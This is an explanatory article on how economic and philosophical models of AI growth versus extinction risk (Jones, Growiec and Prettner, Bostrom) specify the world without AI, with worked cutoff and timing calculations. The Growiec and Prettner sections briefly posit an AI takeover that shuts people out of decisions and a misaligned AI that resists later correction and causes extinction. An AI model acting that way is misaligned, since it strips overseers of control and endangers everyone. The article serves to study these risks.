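# The counterfactual baseline in models of AI growth versus extinction risk

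## What a counterfactual baseline is and what it contains

A small body of work in economics and philosophy treats advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a gamble that could make people much richer and perhaps longer-lived, or could kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calculated how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for AI that raises yearly growth from 2% to 10%. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compared welfare with and without AI that can do all economically valuable work, and found that a planner who cannot remove the risk may prefer to do without the technology. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that for people alive today, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

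The counterfactual baseline is the path a modeller assumes the world would follow if nobody deployed advanced AI, or if deployment came later. The modeller needs it because whether a 5% chance of extinction is worth taking depends on what people gain by taking it, and that gain is the difference between a future with AI and one without. The future without AI has not happened either, so the modeller has to assume what it would look like.

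Critics of AI development have likened it to Russian roulette, which a healthy player can refuse and stay healthy. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, because the patient who declines still has heart disease. He notes that some 170,000 people die every day, and that other powerful technologies may threaten civilisation whether or not AI does. The analogy fits best when only people now alive count, as in his paper. Unlike a patient who refuses surgery, a population replaces its dead, so going without AI looks much less fatal to a planner who also counts future generations.

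### Neither a forecast nor the present continued

Government economists have used baselines for decades. *Setting the Foundation* (2024), a chapter of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidelines for economic analysis, defines the baseline as "the best assessment of the way the world would evolve absent the proposed regulation". The agency warns analysts that comparing the world with and without a policy is not the same as comparing it before and after the policy. The two comparisons differ because the economy changes over time even without regulation.

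The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If consumption per person grew 2% a year without AI, it would double in about 35 years. Anyone who compared a prosperous AI future in 2060 with living standards today would credit AI with that doubling.

A baseline is a conditional estimate of how things would go without AI, which makes it different from a forecast. A forecaster who estimates incomes in 2050 tries to allow for everything likely to affect them, including AI. A modeller who used that forecast as the baseline would be counting some of AI's benefits as part of the world without AI. If society does deploy AI, nobody will ever observe whether the baseline was right.

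Climate researchers face the same difficulty over similarly long periods. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, describes baseline scenarios as "counterfactual constructions", not predictions, in its glossary *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*. It adds that the phrase "business as usual" has fallen out of favour because it is hard to say what usual business would mean over a century. EPA still tells its analysts to aim for business as usual, probably because a pollution rule can often be judged over a few decades. Models of extinction usually add up wellbeing over an unlimited future, which makes their baselines harder to defend than the IPCC's or EPA's.

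Some papers use "baseline" for something other than the world without AI. Growiec and Prettner use it for their best outcome *with* AI, and Jones uses it in one table for his standard discount rate.

### The five ingredients

For a comparison of growth with extinction risk, the modeller has to settle five things about that world:

- The baseline growth rate (g0), which is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The richer people would become anyway, the less AI has to add.
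- Population, including the birth rate. A planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing gives more weight to later years if more people will be alive in them.
- The baseline mortality rate (m0), the yearly chance that an individual dies of ordinary causes. AI deserves credit for longer lives only where medicine would not have produced them without it.
- The background extinction hazard (μ), the yearly probability that humanity dies out from something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic. A future that may end early is worth less.
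- Timing, or whether the forgone AI comes later or never. If it comes later, the baseline eventually contains AI's benefits, along with whatever danger remains by then.

Leaving out one of these components still means making an assumption about it. For instance, leaving out a term for other extinction risks sets their hazard to zero.

Two further rules in EPA's guidelines carry over well to AI. First, conditions in the baseline should also hold in the policy scenario unless the policy changes them. If a model gives the world without AI a yearly chance of nuclear war, it should give the world with AI the same chance, unless the modeller has reason to think AI alters it. Second, analysts may use several baselines when no single description of the world without the policy is reasonable, but they must not combine results from different baselines. EPA used several when it repealed a rule on protected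 waters in 2019, because it could not tell how far individual states would keep regulating on their own. For AI, this second rule matters most for timing. A tolerable risk calculated against a world that never gets AI cannot be used to judge a proposal to wait five years.

### Turning a path into a value

The five ingredients describe a path through time. To compare two such paths, a modeller has to reduce each to a single number using a few standard tools.

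A *hazard rate* is the chance that something happens in a given year, provided it has not happened already. The models use hazard rates for both mortality and extinction. A constant yearly hazard *h* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−hT) over *T* years. Over a century, a yearly hazard of 0.01% comes to about 1%, and a yearly hazard of 0.1% comes to about 9.5%. A yearly hazard of 1% comes to 63%, not 100%, because each year's risk applies only if the world has survived the years before. Over 40 years, the same 1% hazard gives roughly a one-in-three chance, a figure that appears in Jones's paper.

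With a constant hazard, the average time until the event is one divided by the rate. A mortality rate of 1% a year therefore means a life expectancy of 100 years. Bostrom calculates that life expectancy would be around 1,400 years if medicine could hold everyone at the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07% a year.

*Discounting* means giving less weight to benefits the later they arrive. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British finance ministry's guidance for public projects, sets a standard rate of 3.5% a year, so £100 of benefit in 30 years counts as about £36 today. The rate is the sum of 0.5% for impatience, 1% for the chance of catastrophe, and 2% because people in future will be richer and will value an extra pound less. For effects on health and life, the Treasury drops the 2%, reasoning that a year of life does not lose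 value as incomes rise. At the resulting rate of 1.5%, the same £100 counts as about £64.

The Treasury means its 1% to cover disruption from events such as natural disasters, plus a small premium for risks that move with the whole economy. It is not an estimate of extinction risk, so it does not imply the 63% per century above.

Models of AI and extinction discount wellbeing rather than money, so they account for the effect of growing richer separately. Their effective discount rate (r) is the rate of time preference plus the mortality rate minus the birth rate. Deaths raise r because people alive now are less likely to enjoy later years, and births lower it because new people will enjoy them. A constant flow of wellbeing that lasts forever is worth 50 times one year's flow at an effective rate of 2%, and 100 times at 1%. Assumptions about births and deaths can therefore change the value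 of the whole future by a factor of two, even if each person's yearly wellbeing stays the same.

The *curvature of utility* (γ) measures how much less extra consumption matters to people who already have plenty. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of his work for general readers from the Stanford institute SIEPR, Jones explains that another thousand dollars means a lot to a poor person and less to a rich one. In the formula he uses, the wellbeing from consumption *c* is ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where ū is a constant that makes life better than death. When γ is exactly 1, log *c* replaces the second term. The table applies this formula with wellbeing today set to 6 in each column.

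| Consumption relative to today | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.99 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 8.0 | 7.0 |

When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling. At γ = 2, no amount of wealth can raise it by more than a sixth. In the baseline, 35 years of ordinary 2% growth without AI would already bring wellbeing to 6.5, out of a maximum of 7.

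The right value of γ is in dispute. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report to the Treasury, puts the likely range for the United Kingdom at 1 to 1.5 and recommends 1.25, which is lower than the values of 2 and 3 that Jones favours. But that recommendation is for appraising public projects, and it is far from clear that the same value describes how people would value a hundredfold increase in income.

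The last tool is the *value of a year of life* (v), which puts survival and consumption on the same scale. Economists infer it from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones applies that $10 million to a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which gives $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, which is the 6 in the table.

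The value of life rises as people grow richer, since they have more to live for and less use for extra money. With γ = 2, doubling consumption raises it from 6 to 13. Freeman and Groom made a related point about discounting. They recommended discounting health at the ordinary rate instead of a separate one, but noted that if the money value of health grows by about 2% a year, the result hardly changes. A modeller can let life become more valuable over time or discount it more slowly, but doing both would count the same effect twice.

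### The cutoff rule

Suppose a modeller has used these tools to put a value on the future with AI and another on the baseline. Deploying AI leads to the good future only if extinction does not happen. The *expected value* of a gamble is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. If AI causes extinction with probability δ, and extinction has a value of zero, then the expected value of deployment is (1 − δ) times the value of the future with AI. Deployment is the better choice when

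(1 − δ) × value with AI > value of the baseline.

The risk cutoff (δ*) is the probability at which the two sides are equal:

δ* = 1 − (value of the baseline ÷ value with AI).

Jones derives his results from this rule. Bostrom's simplest case has the same form and measures value in remaining years of life. If people have 40 years left without AI and 1,400 with it, the cutoff is an extinction risk of about 97%.

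Setting the value of extinction at zero makes a 10% chance that everyone dies equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would regard the risk to everyone as worse. Giving extinction a negative value would lower the cutoff.

Small changes in the baseline's value can greatly change the cutoff for acceptable risk. For example, if the future with AI is worth 100 and the baseline is worth 95, the cutoff is 5%. If the baseline is really worth 90, the cutoff is 10%, so an error of about 5% in valuing the baseline changes the cutoff by a factor of two. If the baseline is worth 99, the cutoff falls to 1%. If it is worth more than 100, the cutoff is negative, meaning that AI would not be worth deploying even if it were perfectly safe.

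The cutoff moves so much because it depends on a small gap between two large numbers. When the gap is wide, the baseline matters far less. Doubling the baseline in Bostrom's example from 40 years to 80 lowers the cutoff only from 97% to 94%. But in his more modest case, where AI extends remaining life from 40 years to 60, the cutoff is 33%, and adding ten years to the baseline would lower it to 17%.

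A mistaken assumption does not always change the cutoff. If the modeller overestimates the value of both futures by the same proportion, their ratio stays the same and so does the cutoff. This is why population size drops out of Jones's calculation when it is the same with and without AI. Assumptions that change one future more than the other need the closest scrutiny, especially in models where wellbeing has a ceiling and AI brings only wealth, because even very large growth in those models leaves the two futures close in value.

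## How welfare models describe the world without AI

Economic models that weigh AI's benefits against the risk of extinction differ in how they describe growth without AI. In one, the economy stops growing when society switches AI off, while in others it grows forever at about its historical pace. Apart from a few extensions that allow a pause, all the models make go/no-go comparisons, in which a society that turns AI down never gets it later. None includes a separate risk of extinction from other causes.

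### A world that stops growing

Jones set out two models in a 2023 working paper, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). In what he calls the simple model, society runs AI for a chosen number of years and then switches it off permanently. While AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10% a year and humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction. Jones tries risks of 1% and 2%, and says he made both numbers up. Once AI is off, consumption stays constant from then on.

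To keep the problem simple, the model places all the growth and all the risk at the start. If AI runs for T years at a yearly risk of 1%, humanity survives with probability e^(−0.01T), and the survivors consume e^(0.1T) times as much as people do today. The planner multiplies the chance of survival by the wellbeing from this consumption. Neither population size nor the discount rate affects the best T.

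One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of losing everything. A year of life is worth v years of consumption, so the expected loss is 1% of v for each year of life at stake. It pays to keep AI running until

v = AI growth ÷ yearly risk.

Here the right-hand side is 10, and v is about 6 today. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so society should run AI until consumption is high enough to raise v to 10.

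How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility. With γ = 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, a 57% rise in consumption is enough, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. With γ = 3, society stops using AI after 2.4 years, when consumption has risen 27%, at a 2% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5, below today's v of 6, so society never switches AI on in any of the three cases.

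The simple model assumes no growth without AI, which makes AI look better than it should. Jones mentions in the same paper that American living standards have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. At that pace, people would be 57% richer in about 23 years without AI. The planner with γ = 2 is therefore accepting a 4% chance of extinction to reach that income sooner. Even the 55-fold increase would arrive in about 200 years through ordinary growth.

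### Giving the simple model an ordinary economy

Tom Houlden's forum post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) summarises and extends Jones's paper. Houlden lets the economy grow by 2% a year after AI is switched off, and he spreads the extinction risk over the years in which AI runs. If consumption still froze at the switch-off, spreading the risk would leave the best stopping point the same as in Jones's version. The changes in Houlden's results therefore come from the 2% growth.

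In the case where ordinary growth matters most, the best period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15, and the total chance of extinction that the planner accepts falls from about 31% to 14%. Jones's formula gives 37 years when γ is 1.01, AI growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%. With the same values, a discount rate of about 5% reproduces the 15 years.

Houlden also found that including ordinary growth can change the result from a short period of AI use to never deploying AI. With the same AI growth and yearly risk, this happens for γ = 2 and γ = 3 at any discount rate below 7%. In the original model, planners with these values of γ used AI for 4.5 and 2.4 years, respectively.

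Ordinary growth weakens the case for AI in two ways. First, only growth beyond the 2% that people would have had anyway counts as a benefit of AI, so the ratio in the stopping rule falls from 10 to (10% − 2%) ÷ 1% = 8. Second, extinction destroys more, because consumption would have kept growing. The planner therefore replaces v with the value of the whole future divided by what a permanent proportional rise in consumption would add to it. Without growth, this number equals v, which is 6 today. With 2% growth, γ = 2 and a 5% discount rate, it is 8.8, because people later on will have better lives to lose and will gain less from extra consumption. Since 8.8 is already above 8, the planner does not use AI.

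Houlden describes the overall effect of adding ordinary growth as "pretty modest". That is fair for the faster AI growth of 30% that he also considers. With γ = 2 and the same 5% discount rate, ordinary growth shortens the best period of use only from about 5 years to 3.6. But at the 10% AI growth Jones uses, ordinary growth determines whether AI should be used at all. It also matters more to a patient planner, since at a discount rate of 2% it would shorten the 15-year period to less than nine years.

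### Steady growth without AI

In the baseline of Jones's richer model, consumption per person grows by 2% a year for ever and 1% of people die each year. Society decides once whether to deploy AI. Deployment raises growth to 10% a year for ever but brings a one-time probability δ that everyone dies immediately. The reference case comes from this model, with γ at 2, v at 6, and time preference minus the birth rate at 1%.

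The cutoff takes four steps to derive.

1. Set today's consumption at 1. With γ = 2 and v = 6, wellbeing at consumption c is 7 − 1/c. If consumption grows at rate g, wellbeing after t years is 7 − e^(−gt).
2. Add up everyone's wellbeing, giving year t a weight of e^(−rt). The effective discount rate r is 2% here: 1% for time preference minus births, plus 1% for deaths.
3. Sum over all future years. Per person alive at the start, the total is 7/r − 1/(r + g).
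4. Put in the growth rate for each future, and apply the cutoff rule.

The baseline is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325. The future with AI is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

These values are measured in years of today's consumption for each person now alive. The 350 is what the future would be worth if everyone lived at the ceiling of wellbeing from the first day. The number subtracted from it is the shortfall, which is what people lose by starting below the ceiling and climbing towards it. Growth affects only the shortfall, which is 25 in the baseline, so even a perfect economic outcome could not add more than 25.

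For other values of γ above 1, the total in step 3 becomes

(v + 1/(γ − 1)) ÷ r − 1 ÷ [(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)].

Jones also calculates the cutoff for a *singularity*, which he defines as AI delivering infinite consumption at once. The shortfall then disappears. The table lists his cutoffs, assuming mortality is the same in both futures, alongside the values that produce them.

| γ | Baseline value | Value with 10% growth | Value with a singularity | Cutoff, 10% growth | Cutoff, singularity |
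|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 349.5 | 538.1 | 5,300 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 325 | 341.7 | 350 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 316.7 | 322.7 | 325 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The baseline value hardly changes from row to row, but the gap between it and the highest possible value does. With γ = 3, the world without AI already achieves 97% of the highest possible value, and with γ = 1.01 it achieves less than 7%. At γ = 1 or below there is no maximum, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, which is one of his reasons for concentrating on values of γ above 1.

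For a singularity that leaves mortality unchanged, the cutoff splits into two factors:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g0/r).

The factor on the left is the gap between today's wellbeing and the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling. It is 1/7 in the reference case. The other factor is the share of that gap that ordinary growth leaves open over the whole discounted future. It is 1/2 here, so the baseline already includes half of what unlimited wealth could add. Multiplying the two factors gives 1/14, or 7.1%.

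Jones's two models therefore make the same technology look quite different. If the richer model had the simple model's baseline, which has no growth, the world without AI would be worth 300 instead of 325, and the reference cutoff would be 12.2%, two and a half times its actual value.

The baseline also explains why patience lowers the cutoff. When Jones lowers time preference minus births from 1% to −0.45%, the effective discount rate falls from 2% to 0.55%. The singularity cutoff drops from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ = 3. A patient planner gives more weight to distant centuries, when 2% growth will have brought people close to the ceiling even without AI. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff. These figures assume that AI does not change mortality. If it also halved the death rate, the reference cutoff would rise to 29%.

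Jones specifies the baseline's growth more fully than its population. He sets the rate of time preference minus the birth rate at 1%, but doesn't set either rate separately. Since 1% of people die each year, the population would be constant with a time preference of 2% and a birth rate of 1%, but would shrink by 1% a year with a time preference of 1% and no births. The cutoff is the same in both cases. Anyone testing the model against a population projection has to choose a time preference first.

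### A baseline already close to the ceiling

Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 1.75% a year without AI, based on historical data. They acknowledge that ageing populations and diminishing returns to research could lower this rate, and that narrow uses of AI could raise it. Their baseline lasts for ever and contains no extinction risk. They do not model individual deaths, and they allow for population growth by adjusting the discount rate.

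Their baseline is a world without an AI takeover, not necessarily one without AI. In a takeover, AI makes the most important decisions and people can no longer intervene. They expect explosive growth only after a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The baseline therefore covers both a world where transformative AI never arrives and one where it arrives but people stay in charge. Earlier in the paper they say growth would be faster in the second case, but they use 1.75% for both. This probably makes little difference. With γ = 1, a 3% discount rate and AI growth of 30%, raising baseline growth to 3% would lower the cutoff only from 45% to 43%.

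They calculate the highest acceptable probability that AI is misaligned and kills everyone immediately. The table gives their results for AI growth of 30%.

| γ | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Not defined | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% |
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

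The cutoff for γ = 1.5 and a 3% discount rate is 0.28%, not 0.0028% as the paper's text states. The paper's table lists the cutoff as a probability of 0.0028, and recalculating it from the paper's formulas gives the same answer.

The text also claims that a more patient planner would accept more risk. The table supports this for γ = 1 but shows the opposite for γ = 1.5 and 2, where the cutoff is lowest at the lowest discount rate. The reason is the same as in Jones's model. When wellbeing has a ceiling, ordinary growth eventually brings people close to it, and a patient planner is willing to wait.

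Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs for γ = 2 are thousands of times smaller than Jones's because the models differ in how far above subsistence people start. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing at zero when consumption equals 1, which they interpret as bare subsistence, and they start the economy at today's level. Starting consumption of about 47,000 reproduces their tables almost exactly, so they appear to have measured consumption in dollars a year, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. Growth explains almost none of the gap. If Jones had assumed 1.75% growth instead of 2%, his reference cutoff would have been 5.4% instead of 4.9%.

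A person who consumes 47,000 times the subsistence level has very little left to gain from consuming more. With γ = 2, wellbeing today is at 99.998% of its maximum, and even with γ = 1.5 it is above 99.5%. The same assumption makes life very valuable. A year of one person's life is worth about 430 years of consumption (roughly $20 million) with γ = 1.5, and about 47,000 years (roughly $2.2 billion) with γ = 2. By comparison, Jones derives a value of $250,000 from what people actually pay for safety.

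Replacing these values with Jones's v of 6 in Growiec and Prettner's otherwise unchanged calculation raises the cutoff at a 3% discount rate from 0.28% to about 16% for γ = 1.5, and from 0.0012% to about 8% for γ = 2. Removing all growth from their baseline would raise the 0.28% cutoff only to 0.38%. Their finding that almost no risk is tolerable therefore depends on the starting value of v. It is weak evidence about how much risk society should accept, at least for anyone who thinks v should match observed behaviour.

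### When the world without AI has infinite value

With γ below 1, wellbeing has no ceiling, and the baseline can have infinite value. In Growiec and Prettner's case of γ = 0.7, wellbeing eventually grows at 0.3 times the growth rate of consumption, so consumption growth of 1.75% raises it by about 0.53% a year. If the planner discounts at 0.2%, each later year then counts for more than the one before, and the total grows without limit.

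This explains some puzzling entries in their tables. In one exercise, they assume that AI will certainly cause extinction and calculate how far away that date must be for deployment to be worthwhile. With γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and AI growth of 30%, extinction must be about 196 years away. With γ = 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2%, the entry is "no TAI" (transformative AI). The baseline then has infinite value, but any future that ends on a definite date has a finite value, however rich people become before then. The planner would therefore refuse AI even if extinction were a million years away.

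Baseline growth alone decides whether the planner refuses AI whatever the terms. The value of the world without AI becomes finite once growth falls below 0.67% a year, because 0.3 times 0.67% is 0.2%. With baseline growth of 0.5% and AI growth of 10%, the same planner would accept AI even if extinction were certain after about 144 years. It is hard to take either answer seriously as advice. A model whose answer changes this much when growth slows by little more than a percentage point is not much use for comparing futures of unlimited length.

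When the danger is immediate misalignment, the same combination of γ and discount rate gives "not defined". The future without AI is infinitely valuable, and so is the future with AI if humanity survives, so the cutoff rule would have to divide one infinity by another. If baseline growth were below 0.67%, only the future with AI would be infinitely valuable, and the planner would accept any risk short of certainty.

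In two further tables, the baseline is finite and "no TAI" means that one risk alone outweighs the benefits of AI. Growiec and Prettner consider both immediate misalignment and AI that starts out well aligned but resists later correction and causes extinction after 50 years. They fix the probability of one danger at 0.003% and calculate how high a probability of the other the planner would tolerate. With γ = 2, a 0.003% probability of immediate misalignment is already more than the planner will accept at any of their discount rates and growth rates, so the tolerable probability of the other danger would have to be negative.

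### Growth that carries no danger

In their last set of scenarios, Growiec and Prettner let the yearly extinction risk under AI rise with consumption, reasoning that faster growth has side effects that an uncorrectable AI might ignore. The risk keeps rising in one version and levels off at a maximum in the other. With γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and AI growth of 30%, the planner accepts AI only if that maximum is below about 0.009% a year.

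Consumption also rises in the baseline without AI, but more slowly, and there it creates no danger. One possible defense of this difference is that people who remain in charge would spend more on safety as the danger became clear, as in earlier models by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell. That would justify a smaller risk in the baseline, but not necessarily zero risk.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner object more broadly that this literature treats stagnation as "perfectly safe". If a dangerous technology already exists, they argue, further development can reduce the risk by producing technical solutions sooner, or by making people rich enough to pay for more safety. The criticism fits Jones's simple model most closely, because its economy stagnates. The economies in the other baselines grow, but a similar objection applies because these baselines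 also leave out existing dangers. Growiec and Prettner reply in a footnote that a small constant risk from other causes would not change their results qualitatively as long as the planner discounts the future. Houlden points out that a 1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes has the same effect in the simple model as an extra 1% of discounting.

### When AI is coming anyway

Deciding how much to spend on safety, once the world has decided to build AI, requires a different baseline. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and compares futures with more or less safety spending, without including a world without AI. Faster growth therefore cannot count as a reason to take the risk, because people who survive get it at every level of safety spending.

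In Jones's main calculation, extinction destroys only the remaining lives of people already living. He values an American life at $10 million, in line with US government agencies. Consumption per person was about $56,000 in 2023, so each life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The danger arrives only at the end of a ten-year period, when a 40-year-old has 30 years left instead of 40. After adjusting for this and discounting somewhat, he puts the loss at about 120 years of consumption per person.

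This loss is much narrower than the one in Jones's earlier work. In that work's reference case, extinction destroys a baseline worth 325 years of consumption for each person alive today, part of which belongs to people not yet born. In the 2025 paper, Jones sets the value of future generations to zero in the main calculation, though he includes a term for readers who want to add them. He notes that other extinction risks could enter through the discount factor, but he expects them to be too small to matter much.

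If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States. Jones's standard case assumes a 1% extinction risk, half of which spending could eliminate. The optimal spending on safety is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, it falls to 8.3%. Jones considers the $10 million conservative because AI-driven growth would make the remaining years of life more valuable.

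Using the newer consumption figure in the older model would lower v from 6 to about 4.5, because it would mean dividing the same $250,000 per year of life by $56,000 instead of $40,000. In the reference case, that would raise the cutoff from 4.9% to about 6.3%, unless the value people place on their lives has also risen.

The table compares the assumptions and gives one result for each model.

| Model | Growth without AI | Deaths and population | Other extinction risks | Example result |
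|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, simple model | None after AI is switched off | Constant population, no separate death rate | None | Run AI for 4.5 years at 1% risk a year (γ = 2) |
| Houlden | 2% a year | Constant population, no separate death rate | None | Never run AI in the same case, for discount rates below 7% |
| Jones, richer model | 2% a year for ever | 1% die each year; births only reduce the discount rate | None | Cutoff of 4.9% (γ = 2) |
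| Growiec and Prettner | 1.75% a year for ever | No separate death rate; population growth only reduces the discount rate | None | Cutoff of 0.28% (γ = 1.5, 3% discount rate, 30% AI growth) |
| Jones, safety spending | Not applicable, as AI arrives in every case | Only people now living count | None, though the discount factor could include them | Spend 15.8% of GDP a year on safety |

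## AI later or AI never

Jones's cutoffs assume that a society that turns AI down never gets it. A real government could refuse AI this year and accept it in ten years, when researchers may have made it safer. It would then lose ten years of AI's benefits instead of all of them. How much this matters depends on what AI delivers and which people the model counts. Bostrom has published papers that support opposite conclusions on this question.

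### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's go/no-go cutoff of about 97% comes from comparing 1,400 years of life with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to 40 years without it. The 40 years is roughly global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30).

He also allows for life after AI being better as well as longer. If m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after AI, and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after, the cutoff is

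δ* = 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0).

Doubling the quality of life raises the cutoff only from 97.1% to 98.6%, because the extra centuries of life already put it close to 100%. In the modest case, where AI adds 20 years to life, doubling the quality raises the cutoff from 33% to 67%.

In the comments under the paper's web version, Bostrom agreed that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. He also objected to reading 97% as an "acceptable" risk. He replied that the model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy goes up, and leaves out how people value additional years and who gets them.

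The cutoff also depends on the discount rate. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 years today and an expected 40 is worth about 18, so the cutoff drops to 44%. Bostrom's results fit this calculation. With a 3% discount rate and no prospect of safer AI, the best choice in his model is to launch at once if the risk is 20% and never to launch if it is 50%.

### Waiting while people die

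In Bostrom's timing model, society can delay launching AI. Each year, one person in 40 dies of ordinary causes, and safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe at launch by a fixed proportion. Waiting helps people who live to see a safer launch but harms those who die first.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The first year of waiting cuts it by about five percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, each losing an even chance of a very long life, which lowers the average person's chance by about 1.25 points. Waiting that year is clearly worthwhile. But as the risk falls, the yearly improvement shrinks and the people who die lose a better chance of a long life. The yearly gain and loss are equal after 9.4 years, when the risk is down to about 19% and about a fifth of the original population has died. Even so, launching then gives the average person a life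 expectancy of about 910 years, measured from the start, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

The model therefore reduces to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + s),

where s is the continuous yearly rate at which risk shrinks. The table shows Bostrom's best waiting times for several starting risks, and its last column applies this rule.

| Yearly fall in risk | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% | Launch once risk is at or below |
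|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | 97% |
| 0.1% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 years | 93% |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 69% |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |
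| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 0.5% |

Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A commenter spotted the error, and the rule confirms the correction.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If risk falls by 90% a year, it drops to about 1% within two years, and further waiting achieves little. If it falls by only 1% a year, people die faster than the technology improves, so launching immediately is optimal in the model at any risk below 69%. The long waits occur at intermediate rates of progress, except when the starting risk is extremely high. For a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait is under ten years, and it occurs when risk falls by about 8% a year.

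Other assumptions move these dates without changing the pattern much. Discounting at 3% lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries that AI would add count for less. If life after AI is also twice as good, the wait shrinks to 6.7 years, because each year of delay is a year without that better life. It goes back up to 8.4 years if people value each extra year of life less than the one before. Borderline cases can change much more. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, discounting turns an immediate launch into a 29-year wait, and doubling the quality of life turns that wait back into an immediate launch.

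### A pause just before launch

Safety research probably won't advance at a steady pace. In a later model, Bostrom separates the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from any pause between building it and deploying it. He expects a burst of progress at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. In one scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

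If AGI were available today with a 20% risk, the best pause in this scenario would be 1.3 years, exactly when the fast progress ends and the risk has roughly halved. With an 80% risk, the best pause would be 6.3 years, when the next phase ends. The alternative to launching now is therefore a world in which finished AGI is held in a laboratory, which is very different from a world without AI.

In Bostrom's model, the best plan is sometimes to build AGI sooner and then pause before launching it. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk is 20% today, and safety improves by 5% a year until AGI arrives. If society could build AGI immediately, the best plan would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It assumes that speeding up the early stage doesn't harm the safety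 work that follows, which critics of an AI race would dispute.

People can also learn how dangerous a system is during a pause. When Bostrom adds periodic safety tests to the same scenario and leaves the initial risk uncertain, the average pause grows from 1.3 years to 3.2, and the average risk at launch falls from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, good test results shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. A baseline with a fixed launch date leaves out this benefit, because in it society launches on schedule whatever the tests find.

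### Whose lives the baseline counts

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only people now alive. Children born during a pause are excluded, so in the model's world without AI the counted population shrinks by 2.5% a year until nobody is left.

He had earlier worked out the opposite case in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counts everyone who might ever live. According to his later summary, the paper showed that even very long delays to technology can in theory be worthwhile if they lower existential risk, the risk of extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. Suppose, for illustration, that a good future would last 100 million years, with the same wellbeing in every year and no discounting. Waiting a century gives up one millionth of that future, so the wait is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than one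 in a million. Ordinary deaths hardly affect this result. The chance of losing the whole future in the meantime limits the delay, as the background extinction hazard does in Damon Binder's 2021 timing model.

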